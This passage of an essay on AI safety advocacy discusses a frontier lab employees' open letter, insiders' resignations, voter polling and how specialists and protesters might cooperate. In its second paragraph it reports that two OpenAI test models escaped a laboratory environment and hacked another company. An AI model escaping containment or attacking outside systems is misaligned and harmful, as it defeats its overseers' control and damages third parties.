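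The request was also modest. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi points out that the letter asks for tools to slow AI development later, not for anyone to slow it now. The letter also doesn't spell out the threat of extinction, so people could sign without holding any particular view of it. Zvi thinks this wording is why so many did. We therefore can't assume that all 1,293 signatories were convinced by the argument in MIRI's books.

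Events may have persuaded the engineers more than arguments did. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a laboratory environment and hacked another company. A decade of essays on AI risk may have helped the engineers understand what this meant, or they might have been just as worried without reading any.

A few months is also too little time to see what persuaded insiders can do. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that he would like the laboratories to start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, signed but warned that it would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse. His warning is close to Leicht's objection to a halt in one country. Others can only leave, as Robert O'Callahan did when he resigned from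 Google that autumn because his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

The resignation at Anthropic had its largest visible effect on the public. The pollster David Shor, whom Zvi quotes, said that AI's importance to American voters rose as much in one week that autumn as it had in the whole previous year. AI then ranked 22nd of 39 issues, up from 29th of 39 in a ranking Mint cited in August. Insiders may therefore matter partly because voters listen to them, in which case persuading insiders and persuading the public are parts of one strategy. But voters still ranked 21 issues above AI, so the autumn did not show what a government would do if voters put AI near the top.

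### Specialists who check and voters who press

Some campaigners hope to have specialists check the argument and decide which rules would help, while the public supplies the votes and protests that make politicians listen. MIRI's 2024 plan relied on a similar division of work. McCoy thinks safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with organised groups.

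The arrangement depends on people acting on an argument they haven't checked, as some already do. In November 2026, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quoted a 33-year-old marcher who acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction but said many experts were warning about it. He has to choose which experts to trust because AI researchers disagree widely about the risk.

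A layperson who relies on experts also has to believe that they mean what they say. Transformer quotes a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent people in AI safety described the field's mistakes. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as seeking power. Daniel Filan of METR said it was as if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

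Specialists have to tell their allies when those allies are wrong. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts who correct people's complaints about data centres do the cause more harm than good, because they sound as if they think the public is stupid. The post says experts should still correct mistakes, but should also acknowledge the wider complaint, for instance that the companies don't care about the places where they build. Politeness may not be enough if Leicht is right about a halt in one country, because a specialist who agrees with him would have to tell people who had marched for a data centre ban that their victory had made extinction more likely.

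Specialists also have to trust their allies to change course when the evidence changes. Leicht observes that members of a movement often feel betrayed when its goals change. Someone who joined because she lost her job to AI would have no reason to stop protesting if an alignment researcher lowered his estimate of extinction risk.
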